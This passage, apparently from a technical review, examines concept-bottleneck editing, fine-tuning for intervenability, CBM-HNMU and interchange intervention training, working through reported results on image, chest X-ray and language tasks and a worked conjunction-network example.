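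The language model GPT-3 generated the concepts for the other two collections. CLIP, a network that scores how well a text matches an image, then determined which applied to each photograph, so nobody labelled concepts by hand. CIFAR-10 (60,000 small pictures in ten classes) had 143 concepts. For ImageNet, Laguna and colleagues grouped 4,751 generated concepts into 25 clusters and kept four from each, favouring those most strongly associated with the target. The encoder came from Stable Diffusion, a large image generator, and retraining it as a CBM would have taken too much computation. Fine-tuning for intervenability outperformed the other methods they had the computing power to run.

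These two results show that the method scales to large pretrained encoders and doesn't need human labels for training. They are weaker evidence about how well correction by users would work, because the "true" concept values come from CLIP, and each edit passes information from one network to another. CLIP is good at recognising what is in a picture, so a classifier that receives its values for 143 concepts ought to improve, but a person might disagree with some of those values.

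### Chest X-rays

The medical experiments used MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston, and CheXpert, from Stanford. Both come with fourteen labels that a program extracted from radiologists' reports. The target was whether the X-ray showed any finding. The other thirteen labels served as concepts, including pneumonia, fracture, pleural effusion and support devices. Laguna and colleagues kept one image per patient and discarded images with uncertain labels, which left roughly 50,000 images in each collection.

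Edits didn't improve the untuned networks' predictions on either collection. This is striking because most of the concepts are findings, such as pneumonia, and the target is whether the X-ray shows any finding. A full set of true concept values therefore nearly determines the target.

Laguna and colleagues suggest that black-box networks may not rely strongly on these concepts when the task is hard. A weak probe could produce the same result, since an edit through a bad probe changes the activation in the wrong way. But fine-tuning changed only the head, leaving the encoder, the probe and the editing procedure as they were, and afterwards edits worked. This shows at least that the edited activations contained information that the old head did not use.

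The fine-tuned networks were also more accurate than the CBMs and gained more from edits. The CBM for MIMIC-CXR was trained on concept labels for about 43,400 images, eight times as many as the probe and head had for fine-tuning. In a 2023 workshop version of the work, Laguna and colleagues claimed only that fine-tuned X-ray classifiers "can be as intervenable" as CBMs, but in the 2024 paper they describe the classifiers as more intervenable.

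Post hoc CBMs did no better here than on the incomplete synthetic data. Correcting their concepts helped slightly, made no difference or did harm, with or without the extra linear predictor. For a hospital with a trained classifier and a few thousand labelled images, the post hoc CBM is the obvious alternative to fine-tuning for intervenability, so the comparison between them is arguably the most important one. Both methods start from the same encoder and the same validation data.

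Excluding uncertain labels probably made the task cleaner than it would be in a clinic. A second doctor's correction is likely to be most valuable, and most open to dispute, when the radiologist's report hedged about a finding.

### Predictions that nobody corrects

Most predictions in a working hospital would probably go uncorrected, so accuracy without edits matters at least as much as the intervention curve. The table shows averages over ten runs. Its synthetic results are for the data in which the concepts determine the target.

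| Method | AUROC, synthetic | AUROC, AwA2 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, MIMIC-CXR | Brier, synthetic | Brier, MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned black box | 0.686 | 0.996 | 0.879 | 0.789 | 0.460 | 0.444 |
| CBM | 0.713 | 0.988 | – | 0.765 | 0.410 | 0.427 |
| Post hoc CBM | 0.707 | 0.996 | 0.888 | 0.801 | 0.285 | 0.301 |
| Appended concepts | 0.682 | 0.996 | 0.876 | 0.773 | 0.470 | 0.459 |
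| Multitask fine-tuning | 0.687 | 0.997 | 0.870 | 0.785 | 0.471 | 0.450 |
| Fine-tuned for intervenability | 0.695 | 0.996 | 0.873 | 0.808 | 0.285 | 0.314 |

Fine-tuning for intervenability hardly changed how well the models ranked cases on three of the four datasets. On synthetic data, the score rose from 0.686 to 0.695, a small change compared with the standard deviation of about 0.05 between runs. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.879 to 0.873, which is also small but probably real, because the runs varied by only 0.003 or less. The score clearly improved only on MIMIC-CXR, from 0.789 to 0.808.

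It is doubtful that the edits produced that gain by making the head rely on clinical concepts, because the post hoc CBM reached 0.801, well over half of the improvement, with a head that was never trained on edited activations. Extra data can't be the whole explanation either, because the two other fine-tuned networks used the same validation images and got slightly worse. Perhaps the original head had overfitted its training data. A new head with only thirteen inputs has little scope for overfitting, and training a head on constantly changing versions of each activation may have a similar benefit. Laguna and colleagues also describe a regularising effect. Retraining the head on unedited activations would have helped to identify the cause of the gain.

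The network with appended concepts probably fell to 0.773 because its inputs at test time differed from those in training. During training, the head received the true values of about half the concepts for every image, and it may have come to rely on them. When tested without corrections, it received none, and all the concept inputs were set to 0.5.

The Brier scores improved more than the AUROCs, from 0.460 to 0.285 on synthetic data and from 0.444 to 0.314 on MIMIC-CXR. Laguna and colleagues attribute this to better calibration. The post hoc CBM again did equally well or better, so training on edits can't be necessary for the improvement. On AwA2, the Brier score barely improved (0.199 to 0.195).

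The synthetic figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Half of the synthetic points belong to each class, so always predicting 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25, or 0.5 if the score is summed over both classes. If 0.460 and 0.285 are plain scores, both networks did worse than that. If they are summed scores, the fine-tuned network's 0.285 is too low, because even a perfectly calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.695 can't score below 0.305 on balanced data. The calibration curves are better evidence. On the synthetic data and both X-ray collections, the fine-tuned network's predicted probabilities matched the observed frequencies more closely than those of the untuned network or the CBM. Laguna and colleagues didn't plot a curve for the post hoc CBM, the only other method with comparable Brier scores.

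The exception is CUB, where both the fine-tuned network and the post hoc CBM were visibly less accurate without edits than the untuned network. Laguna and colleagues attribute this to a poor association between the concepts and the activations that the black-box network had learned. Their explanation is consistent with both methods losing accuracy, since both make the prediction depend more on the probe's output. If the probe predicts bird concepts poorly, a head that relies on it will do worse until someone corrects the concepts.

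Mediocre probes can't fully explain the damage, though, because the probes on the X-rays were mediocre too, and fine-tuning improved uncorrected predictions there. Unlike the X-ray data, CUB has 200 classes and fewer than 60 photographs of each across the training, validation and test sets, so the head had few examples per species to learn from. And at β = 1, the loss didn't penalize errors on unedited photographs. Any of these could explain the damage, and CUB would be the best dataset for trying a smaller β.

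### Corrections that are always right

Every edit in the 2024 experiments set a concept to its true value according to the dataset. The experiments involved no doctors and didn't simulate user mistakes, so the intervention curves show what perfect corrections would achieve.

Tests that use only perfect corrections may especially overstate how well a fine-tuned network would do in practice. Corrections don't change an untuned X-ray classifier's predictions, so a wrong one does no harm. Once the head has learned to rely on the concept, a doctor who mistakes a skin fold for a collapsed lung will move the prediction in the wrong direction, possibly by a lot. Fine-tuning used only correct corrections, so it didn't train the head to limit the effect of wrong ones.

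Medical researchers who study CBMs have found the same limitation. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), researchers replaced a cancer-imaging model's wrong concept predictions with the true labels before diagnosis. The AUROC rose by 0.011 for breast masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. The paper calls this an oracle analysis, because it assumes that someone already knows which predictions are wrong, and recommends tests in which radiologists choose what to review. Even with perfect corrections and the same procedure, the benefit depended heavily on the kind of lesion.

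On the X-ray data, the end of an intervention curve, where a doctor has supplied all thirteen concepts, has little practical value. By then she has already decided whether the film shows a finding and doesn't need the classifier. The practical value lies in the first one or two corrections, and the paper gives no figures for those.

Using true concept values also makes it harder to say why the edits work. Writing a true value into an activation gives the head new information about the patient, and fine-tuning can teach the head to use that information wherever the edit puts it. In principle, this might work even with a probe that had learned nothing about effusions. Repeating the fine-tuning with a probe trained on shuffled concept labels would test this, but Laguna and colleagues don't report doing so.

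A second useful control would be to make the edit without adding any information. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark for concept-based models built on artificial images of robots, does this by "correcting" each concept to the value the model already predicts, rounded to 0 or 1. Any change in accuracy must then come from the replacement itself. The benchmark also uses a language model instead of an expert to answer the concept questions, which gives less reliable corrections than the dataset's labels. Both tests would be easy to apply to black-box networks with probes.

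### Writing the correction into the weights

Each of Laguna and colleagues' edits affects only one prediction, so if a classifier keeps confusing the same two flowers, a user has to correct it each time. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) object to this in *Intervening in Black Box* and propose CBM-HNMU, a method that changes the network's weights so that the correction applies to all future images. Their complaint that Laguna and colleagues' 2024 approach doesn't modify the black box is true of the edits, but the fine-tuning does modify the head.

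CBM-HNMU builds a small concept bottleneck as a temporary stand-in for part of the network, repairs the stand-in, and trains the network to imitate it:

1. Find the classes that the network most often mistakes for one another on validation data. For one network trained on flowers, there were seven, including sword lily and bougainvillea.
2. Ask ChatGPT for a list of concepts in plain language. Extract the image regions that the network's hidden layer responds to, and use CLIP to score how well these regions match each concept.
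3. Fit a linear model that predicts the network's own outputs for the confused classes from the concept scores.
4. Use gradients to find the concepts that most often lower the score of the correct class or raise the score of a wrong one, and set their weights in the linear model to zero.
5. Train the original network to match the repaired model on the confused classes and a frozen copy of itself on all the others. This is *distillation*, in which one network learns from another's output probabilities.

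The procedure does not require a person to take part. In one of Xiong and colleagues' examples, a network misclassified a sword lily as a bougainvillea because it found a prominent spike in the centre of both flowers. After the procedure removed the spike concept, the network relied less on the centre and more on the petals, and classified the image correctly.

The accuracy gains were consistent and mostly small. Xiong and colleagues tested three networks on five image collections and three more networks on three of the five. Accuracy rose in all 24 comparisons, by between 0.17 and 2.64 percentage points, and by about one point on average. The largest gain was on CIFAR-10, from 80.92% to 83.56%. They also trained an ordinary CBM and a post hoc CBM with the same encoder:

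| Images | Black box | Black box after CBM-HNMU | Post hoc CBM | CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 94.28% | 95.36% | 93.58% | 92.57% |
| CUB | 62.41% | 62.67% | 58.20% | 54.53% |
| Aircraft | 64.63% | 64.94% | 64.45% | 56.31% |

On CUB, where fine-tuning for intervenability had lowered accuracy, CBM-HNMU raised it by a quarter of a point. The comparison isn't quite fair, because CBM-HNMU only has to improve predictions without user input, not make the network editable as well.

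It is less clear how much of the gain comes from removing harmful concepts. Xiong and colleagues repeated the procedure with random concepts on six pairings of network and dataset. Random removal also improved on the original network every time, by 0.30 points on average, compared with 0.72 for removing the concepts judged harmful. About two fifths of the gain therefore did not depend on choosing the right concepts. It may come from the extra training on validation data or from distillation itself, which often improves a network slightly.

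The supplement to *Intervening in Black Box* supports the same conclusion. For a small vision transformer on the flower images, removing the harmful concepts improved the stand-in's accuracy by only 0.18 points, but the network that learned from it improved by 0.96 points. The supplement also reports that the number of concepts to remove was the best value from several experiments. When the typical gain is under a point, choosing the best of several runs can account for a noticeable part of it.

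To test whether the removed concepts make sense to people, Xiong and colleagues showed thirty volunteers without expert knowledge images from pairs of confused classes. The volunteers rated whether the removed concept was a cue to the right class, a cue to the wrong one, or common to both. The average ratings were above the midpoint for all three, which Xiong and colleagues take as evidence that the same features mislead people and networks. The ratings are at least evidence that the removed concepts are visible and relevant.

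CBM-HNMU corrects errors that recur across many validation images, but a doctor who sees an effusion that the classifier has missed can't use it to change that prediction. It also doesn't measure whether the network responds to concept edits. A hospital could use CBM-HNMU to remove recurrent errors and fine-tuning for intervenability to allow corrections to individual cases. But distillation changes the network's weights, so the probe and the editable head would have to come afterwards.

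In *Beyond Explanation*, Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to medical images. They connect an existing image encoder to BioMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medicine, and build a concept bottleneck on top. They then edit concepts to find which ones the predictions depend on, ask clinicians which of those are spurious, and fine-tune the model on examples that counteract the spurious ones. On ultrasound images from the Mayo Clinic and a subset of CheXpert, accuracy held steady and occasionally improved. Here the clinicians contribute during debugging, when they can take their time, and a single judgement affects the predictions for every later patient.

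These works extend the general idea but use different models and measure success differently. No independent group appears to have rerun the 2024 experiments, so the evidence that fine-tuning makes X-ray classifiers more responsive to corrections than CBMs still comes from one team and two datasets whose labels came from the same program.

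## Interchange intervention training: matching a network to a causal model

Fine-tuning for intervenability trains a head on concept values that are true of the input, so it has no labels to teach the head how the prediction should change when a concept takes a false value. *Interchange intervention training* (IIT) gets such labels from a *causal model*, a set of explicit rules for computing the target from concepts. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. A developer copies part of the network's activation on one input into its computation on another, uses the causal model to work out what the output should now be, and trains the network to produce that output.

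### Aligning a causal model with a network

A *structural causal model* consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule that computes each variable from the ones that directly affect it. For example, a causal model of whether a chest X-ray is abnormal could have two true-or-false variables, "effusion" and "fracture", and an output that is "abnormal" if either is true and "normal" otherwise. For a patient with an effusion and no fracture, the output is "abnormal". An intervention that sets "effusion" to false changes the output to "normal", even though the X-ray still shows an effusion.

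A neural network also fits this definition, with neurons as the variables and arithmetic as the rules. An *alignment* pairs each intermediate variable of the causal model with a group of neurons. It might pair "effusion" with the first 20 neurons in a layer and "fracture" with the next 20. The developer chooses the alignment before training. The neurons needn't encode their paired variables yet, because the training is supposed to make them do so.

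An *interchange intervention* uses two inputs, a *base* and a *source*:

1. Run the network on the source and record the values of the aligned neurons.
2. Run the network on the base, but overwrite those neurons with the recorded values.
3. Let the rest of the network compute its output as usual.

The causal model goes through the same steps. If the base patient has an effusion but no fracture, and the source patient has neither, swapping "effusion" should turn "abnormal" into "normal". *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps on which the network and the causal model give the same output. It equals ordinary accuracy if the base and the source are always the same input (*Causal Abstraction*, 2023).

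If the two agree for every possible pair of base and source, the causal model is a *causal abstraction* of the network. One can then use the causal model to predict how a swap would affect the network.

### The loss and its two gradient paths

Write C for the causal model, N for the network, V for one of the causal model's variables and Π(V) for the neurons aligned with it. The IIT loss is

L = Σ Loss( C(b, V from s), N(b, Π(V) from s) )

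where the sum runs over pairs of a base b and a source s. The first term is the causal model's output for the base when V has the value it takes on the source. This output serves as the label. The second term is the network's output after the matching swap, and Loss is an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy. If the causal model has several variables, each gets its own loss of this kind. Developers usually add the ordinary loss on unswapped inputs, so that the network keeps learning the task itself.

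The swapped activation takes the aligned neurons' values from the encoder's run on the source and all other values from its run on the base. During backpropagation, the gradient passes through the head and splits at this layer, flowing through the aligned neurons into the source run and through the remaining neurons into the base run. The encoder's weights therefore receive two updates for each swap.

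Updates through the source train the encoder to put the information about effusions into the aligned neurons, in a form the head can use with any base. Updates through the base train it to keep that information out of the other neurons, at least in any form that influences the head. If the encoder stores a second copy of "effusion" elsewhere and the head uses it, a swap changes the aligned copy but leaves the second with the base's value, so the output is wrong and the loss goes up. IIT thus penalizes the duplicate storage that Tucker and colleagues needed dropout probes to get around. A method that freezes the encoder, like that of Laguna and colleagues, can only change which copy the head uses.

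### A conjunction network that fails six swaps

A network can give the right answer on every input and still disagree with the causal model after a swap. Geiger and colleagues show this with a network that computes whether two inputs, P and Q, are both true. True is 1 and false is 0. There are two hidden neurons:

H₁ = 0.45P + 0.05Q

H₂ = 0.05P + 0.5Q

The output is H₁ + H₂ − 1, and the network predicts "true" if this score is above 0.

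| P, Q | H₁ | H₂ | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
| true, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | false |
| false, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | false |
| false, false | 0 | 0 | −1 | false |

The causal model has a variable V₁ that copies P, a variable V₂ that copies Q, and an output that is true if V₁ and V₂ are both true. The alignment pairs V₁ with H₁ and V₂ with H₂. Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs of base and source, and swapping either variable in each pair gives 32 interchange interventions.

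Suppose the base is (false, true), the source is (true, false), and we swap V₁. The causal model then has V₁ = true from the source and V₂ = true from the base, so its output is "true". In the network, H₁ becomes 0.45 and H₂ stays at 0.50. The score is 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05, so the network predicts "false".

The network fails because each hidden neuron also depends slightly on the other neuron's input. When P and Q are both true, this dependence adds 0.05 to each hidden neuron, and the score is above 0 only with both additions. After a swap between different inputs, at least one addition is missing. Eight of the 32 interventions should give "true", and the network gets only two of these right, the ones in which the base and the source are both (true, true). In four of the six failures the score is exactly 0, and in the other two it is −0.05. The network gives the correct output for all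 24 interventions that should give "false", so its interchange intervention accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%.

That figure looks good even though the network fails every swap between different inputs that should produce "true". The average can be high despite this kind of failure whenever most swaps have an easy answer.

One training update on the swap above repairs all six failures. The weights that Geiger and colleagues print match a gradient step of size 0.1 on the logistic loss. The network gives "true" a probability of σ(−0.05) = 0.4875, which leaves an error of 0.5125, and multiplying by the step size gives 0.05125. Each parameter changes by this amount times its own influence on the score:

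- The bias rises from −1 to −0.9488.
- The output weights rise from 1 to 1.0231 for H₁ and 1.0256 for H₂, because H₁ was 0.45 and H₂ was 0.50.
- The gradient that flows into the source's run reaches the weights of H₁. Only P is true in the source, so only the weight on P changes, from 0.45 to 0.5012.
- The gradient that flows into the base's run reaches the weights of H₂. Only Q is true in the base, so only the weight on Q changes, from 0.5 to 0.5512.

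The same swap now gives 1.0231 × 0.5012 + 1.0256 × 0.5512 − 0.9488 = 0.129, so the network predicts "true". The other swap that had scored −0.05 now also scores 0.129, and the four ties rise to about 0.18. Among the swaps that should give "false", the highest score is −0.28. All 32 swaps give the correct prediction, and the four ordinary predictions are also correct.

H₁ still depends on Q with a weight of 0.05, and H₂ still depends on P. The update didn't remove this unwanted dependence, but it gave the network enough margin that the dependence no longer matters. A probe could still recover both P and Q from H₁ alone, since H₁ has a different value for each of their four combinations. A network can therefore have perfect interchange accuracy, meaning that its output responds correctly to swaps, even if the aligned neurons encode more than the variable they are aligned with.

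### What zero loss guarantees

If the IIT loss is zero over all pairs of inputs, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. The loss is a sum of terms that are each at least zero, so if the total is zero, every term is zero. If a term can only be zero when the network's output matches the causal model's, then the two outputs match for every base and source, which is the definition of causal abstraction.

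A network can agree with the causal model on every swap without reaching zero loss. After the update, the conjunction network agrees on all 32 swaps, but it gives the correct answer in the repaired example a probability of only 0.53, so the loss is well above zero. Geiger and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since training rarely reaches zero loss. The logistic loss can't reach zero with finite weights. *CAuSE* (2025), which applies IIT to explanations of image-and-text classifiers, describes the method as guaranteeing analogous effects on both levels, but this is true only when training has fully succeeded.

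Checking every pair is also impractical for all but the smallest tasks. *Causal Abstraction* describes a puzzle with four positions and three possible shapes in each, which makes 81 inputs. These give 6,561 swaps for one variable and 531,441 for two variables with separate sources. For photographs, researchers have to sample swaps, and agreement on the sample may not extend to new images.

The guarantee also depends on the alignment. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give another conjunction network whose hidden layer rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees. The network is right on all four inputs, but copying H₁ from (true, true) into (false, true) gives a score of 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so it predicts "false" where the causal model gives "true". Rotating the activation back by 20 degrees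 before each swap, and reapplying the rotation afterwards, makes every swap agree with the causal model. Their method, distributed alignment search, finds such rotations by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed.

Too much freedom in choosing the alignment makes the result meaningless. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that under fairly weak assumptions, arbitrarily complex alignments can match any network to any algorithm. They reached 100% interchange accuracy on a task of working out which person a sentence refers to, using randomly initialised language models that can't do the task. IIT avoids this problem when the developer fixes a simple alignment before training. The problem arises when someone searches for an alignment after training and reports a high score as evidence of how the network works.

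Even a perfect score with a simple alignment may not show what the aligned neurons represent. The 2023 paper describes a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs from it in a single word. With 100% accuracy, swaps matched a causal model that has a variable for whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". Further analysis showed that the aligned part of the activation represented the two words separately. It contained all the information needed to compute the entailment, but the model had not yet computed it at that point.

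Swaps also produce activations that no input would. The state that repaired the first conjunction network, (0.45, 0.50), is not in its table. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping individual coordinates must eventually produce such activations unless the natural ones fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. If they fill a disc of radius r, for example, combining coordinates from two points on its edge can give a point r√2 from the centre. An unusual activation is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the head's output, but misleading if it triggers a pathway that is inactive on real inputs, because the output can then match the causal model for a reason unrelated to normal predictions. The IIT loss does not penalise creating such a pathway.

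Plain IIT never swaps the neurons outside the alignment, so *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a stricter version that does.

### Pointing at handwritten digits

Geiger and colleagues first tested IIT on MNIST-PVR, a task in which each image is a two-by-two grid of handwritten digits. The top-left digit is a pointer. If it is 0 to 3, the answer is the top-right digit; if 4 to 6, the bottom-left; and if 7 to 9, the bottom-right. The causal model has one variable for each of the four digits and a rule for following the pointer. It takes the digits from the labels, so it doesn't have to recognise handwriting.

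The training images never have 1, 2 or 3 at the top right; 4, 5 or 6 at the bottom left; or 0, 7, 8 or 9 at the bottom right. Each digit is therefore missing from exactly one of the three answer positions. A network can handle the missing combinations of digit and position at test time if it treats the three positions alike, but ordinary training doesn't require it to.

Geiger and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image network. They split one of its early layers into quadrants and aligned each quadrant with the digit directly below it. They compared these kinds of training:

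- *Standard* training uses only the images and answers.
- *Multitask* training adds four linear classifiers that predict each digit from its quadrant of the layer, and lets their errors change the network's weights.
- *Augmentation* copies a random quadrant of one image into a random quadrant of another, and uses the causal model to label the result.
- *Typed IIT* treats the four variables as interchangeable, so it can copy the activation for a digit in one position into any other position.
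- *Untyped IIT* swaps only between matching positions, such as top right with top right.

| Training | Test accuracy | Interchange accuracy, training images | Interchange accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| Multitask | 0.00% | 89.35% | 20.50% |
| Augmentation | 90.90% | 98.90% | 92.00% |
| Untyped IIT | 0.09% | 99.47% | 16.88% |
| Typed IIT | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |
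| Typed IIT and multitask | 96.01% | 99.10% | 96.64% |

All the networks were at least 99% accurate on the training images. The row for untyped IIT shows that swapping activations alone didn't produce the jump from 0% to 93.93% on the test images. A swap between matching positions can never put a 2 at the top right, because no training image has one there, but a typed swap can copy one from the bottom left. Augmentation does the same with pixels and reaches 90.90%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the causal model's information that the positions are interchangeable, and swapping activations instead of pixels adds about three points.

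Swapping quadrants so early in the network is probably much like swapping the digits themselves. Each number in the layer depends on a small patch of the image, so a quadrant contains little besides its own digit. This may be why augmentation also gave high interchange accuracy, and why even standard training reached 88.80% on the training images. Aligning layers closer to the output was ineffective.

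Of the methods here, multitask training is closest to fitting a probe and then improving the representations it reads. It trained the quadrants to encode the digits, but changed interchange accuracy by less than a point and left test accuracy at zero. Laguna and colleagues' multitask fine-tuning was similarly unhelpful for concept edits. However, adding the multitask classifiers to typed IIT raised test accuracy by about two points, so encouraging the encoding seems to help once another part of the loss makes the network use it.

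Untyped IIT also had the highest interchange accuracy on the training images and the lowest on the test images. A developer who measured interchange accuracy only on the training images would conclude that the network had learned the causal model.

### Following commands on a grid

In ReaSCAN, the second task, a network receives a grid containing coloured shapes and a command that names one of them, such as a small yellow cylinder, and has to output the moves that bring an agent to it. The causal model extracts the size, colour and shape from the command, finds the object, computes its horizontal and vertical distances from the agent, and derives the moves from those distances.

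The network combines an image encoder with recurrent networks that process the command and generate the actions. For the word that names the shape, it produces 75 numbers, and Geiger and colleagues assigned 25 each to size, colour and shape. The part that generates the actions starts from 100 numbers, and they assigned 50 to each distance. These divisions were arbitrary, and IIT had to train the network to encode the right information in each block.

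Four tests each used a different kind of example that was missing from the training data. For the colour test, the training data included yellow circles and red squares but no commands about a yellow square. The size test used small cylinders in the same way. For the direction test, the training data had no targets south-west of the agent, and for the length test, it had no routes longer than ten actions. An answer counted only if the whole series of actions was right. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of correct answers without a swap, and the second is the percentage that matched the causal model after a swap.

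| Training | New colour | New size | New direction | New length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.98 / 44.26 | 41.67 / 35.57 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 5.72 / 0.30 |
| Multitask | 76.91 / 68.42 | 39.46 / 45.83 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 9.05 / 0.19 |
| IIT | 74.12 / 70.63 | 65.65 / 65.18 | 0.26 / 5.24 | 10.20 / 4.75 |
| IIT and multitask | 80.37 / 70.73 | 74.84 / 75.34 | 14.72 / 11.79 | 25.82 / 8.49 |

IIT alone had a clear advantage in ordinary accuracy only on new sizes. It did slightly worse than multitask training on new colours and slightly better on new lengths. Neither difference means much, because results varied by about five or six points between the three runs of each method. The combination did best in every column. The two hard tests remained largely unsolved, and the interchange accuracies of 11.79% and 8.49% mean that the causal model poorly predicts what the best network does there.

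Geiger and colleagues didn't try augmentation on ReaSCAN. Given the MNIST-PVR results, that would be the most useful comparison to add, because it would separate the effect of the extra examples from that of the swaps.

### Right answers without the intended structure

The third task, MQNLI, provides that separation. It is an artificial version of natural language inference with quantifiers, adverbs and negation. One example pairs "every baker happily eats some stale bread" with "some angry baker does not eat some bread", and the correct label is contradiction. An earlier BERT model reached about 90% accuracy on this task, but *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) found that such a model only partly followed the logical steps used to generate the data.

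The causal model here has one intermediate variable, the relation between the two verb phrases. In the example, "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eats some bread", and the causal model derives the label from this relation and the remaining words. Geiger and colleagues aligned the variable with BERT's activation at the verb of the first sentence, and tried six layers.

They used 50,000 base examples with 20 sources each, giving a million pairs per pass through the data. They tried to ensure that the swap should change the final label for half of the sources. This addresses the weakness in the conjunction network, where most swaps had an easy answer. For comparison, augmentation replaced the verb phrases in one example with those from another and took the new label from the causal model.

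IIT brought both ordinary accuracy and interchange accuracy close to 100% when the variable was aligned with the sixth layer or a later one. Aligning it with the first few layers gave worse results. Augmentation gave perfect ordinary accuracy but very low interchange accuracy. Augmentation, which needs no alignment, is therefore enough for anyone who cares only about the labels.

The result matters more for concept edits, because two networks can learn from the same causal model and be equally accurate on the task, yet respond quite differently when someone changes an activation. The swap tested only the position the researchers had chosen, so the network trained with augmentation might still compute the relation between the phrases at a different word or across several. But a known position is useful to someone who needs to edit the concept, and only IIT provided one.

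### Two labels for the same edit

Suppose again that an X-ray is abnormal if it shows an effusion or a fracture, and that a patient has only an effusion. If we change "effusion" to false in the activation, the loss that Laguna and colleagues use still trains the network to predict "abnormal", because that is the patient's true label. IIT trains it to predict "normal", because the rule gives that label when neither finding is present.

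Laguna and colleagues' experiments avoid this conflict by inserting only true values. Their definition also allows a developer to draw false values, but because the label stays the same, this would train the head to ignore the edit. Whether a method can train a network to respond properly to false values depends on the label, and of the two methods, only IIT changes the label along with the concept.

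| | Fine-tuning for intervenability | IIT |
|---|---|---|
| New activation | Found by a search that uses a probe | Copied in part from another input |
| Label | The input's true target | The causal model's output after the swap |
| Values trained on | True values | True and false values |
| Weights trained | The head | The encoder and the head |

This makes IIT better suited to hypothetical edits, such as removing the effusion to see how much it contributes to the diagnosis. A network that matches the causal model will respond to that edit as the rule requires. Fine-tuning for intervenability gives no reason to expect this, although the head may extrapolate sensibly from the true values it was trained on.

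The same property is a disadvantage when the doctor is wrong. IIT trains the network to act on whatever value the aligned neurons encode, even if that value is false and the rest of the film contradicts it. A head trained on true values may also follow a mistaken correction, but IIT explicitly trains the network to do so.

The labels in IIT are also only as reliable as the causal model that produces them, whereas target labels in a dataset describe real cases. In all three experiments, the causal model was exactly right because it came from the rules that define the task. The results therefore don't show how well IIT works with an incomplete or mistaken model, which is the kind most developers would have.

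### What IIT needs in return

The main requirement of IIT is that a researcher supply the causal structure, as *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out in proposing a way for networks to learn about their own structure. This would be fairly easy for Laguna and colleagues' X-rays, where the target is roughly whether any of the findings is present. For grading arthritis from ten clinical concepts, someone would have to estimate a rule from data or write one down that radiologists may not agree on.

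Some tasks have a trivial causal model. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), language models learn to report one of their own internal signals. During training, the researchers replace the signal with a random value and use that value as the label, so no further rule is needed to determine the correct output.

IIT also needs an alignment, and the choice affects the outcome. Geiger and colleagues report that the choice of neurons mattered substantially on ReaSCAN, in addition to the failures with late layers on MNIST-PVR and early layers on MQNLI. A probe is little help in choosing the alignment, as with Huang and Chang's counting network. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested a language model on sentences such as "Sarah walked because she" in their paper on *pyvene*, a software library for interventions that also supports IIT. A linear probe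 could tell whether the name was typically male or female with 100% accuracy at almost every layer and word position, but swaps along a trained direction changed the pronoun at far fewer of them.

Training can fail even when the causal model is correct and the alignment is reasonable. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that for 21 of 30 small programs, the transformer trained with the stricter version of IIT failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs.

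The last requirement is a supply of source inputs whose concept values the causal model can determine. For X-rays, this means that both films in each pair need concept labels. The choice of pairs affected performance on ReaSCAN, though Geiger and colleagues left the details to future work. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) provides some evidence from a related problem that carefully pairing base and source inputs helps little on its own. It tests ways of locating variables in language models whose weights stay fixed, so the result could differ when the weights are trained.

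Edits made after training also need a source if they are to take the form the network has learned. This method has no probe that a doctor could set to add an effusion, so the software would have to copy the aligned neurons' activations from the X-ray of another patient who has an effusion. If the loss were zero, any such patient's X-ray would work, because every source with an effusion would lead to the same prediction. In practice, the prediction may depend on which patient the software picks. The three experiments didn't test edits made through a probe, so they don't show whether a network trained on swaps would respond equally well to an activation that a search had adjusted to satisfy a probe.

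## Causal proxy models: concept edits that imitate rewritten restaurant reviews

In every experiment by Geiger and colleagues, a set of rules determined the right output after a swap. Restaurant reviews have no such rules, so nobody can calculate how many stars a diner who gave four would have given if the food had been bad. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) get the missing label by running the original network on a version of the review that complains about the food. They then train a copy of the network, the *causal proxy model*, to produce the same output from the unedited review when they edit the copy's activation.

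### Reviews with one aspect changed

The rewritten reviews come from *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), a dataset built from 2,299 restaurant reviews on OpenTable. Paid online workers edited one aspect of a review at a time (food, service, ambiance or noise). They tried to make the review positive about that aspect, make it negative, or make it not mention the aspect at all, while leaving everything else unchanged. The edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled the aspects of each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched what the editor intended.

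In a simplified example from Abraham and colleagues, the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" gets four stars. The version with terrible lobster gets two, and the version with a friendly waiter gets five. Two texts from the same original that differ in only one aspect's label form an *edit pair*.

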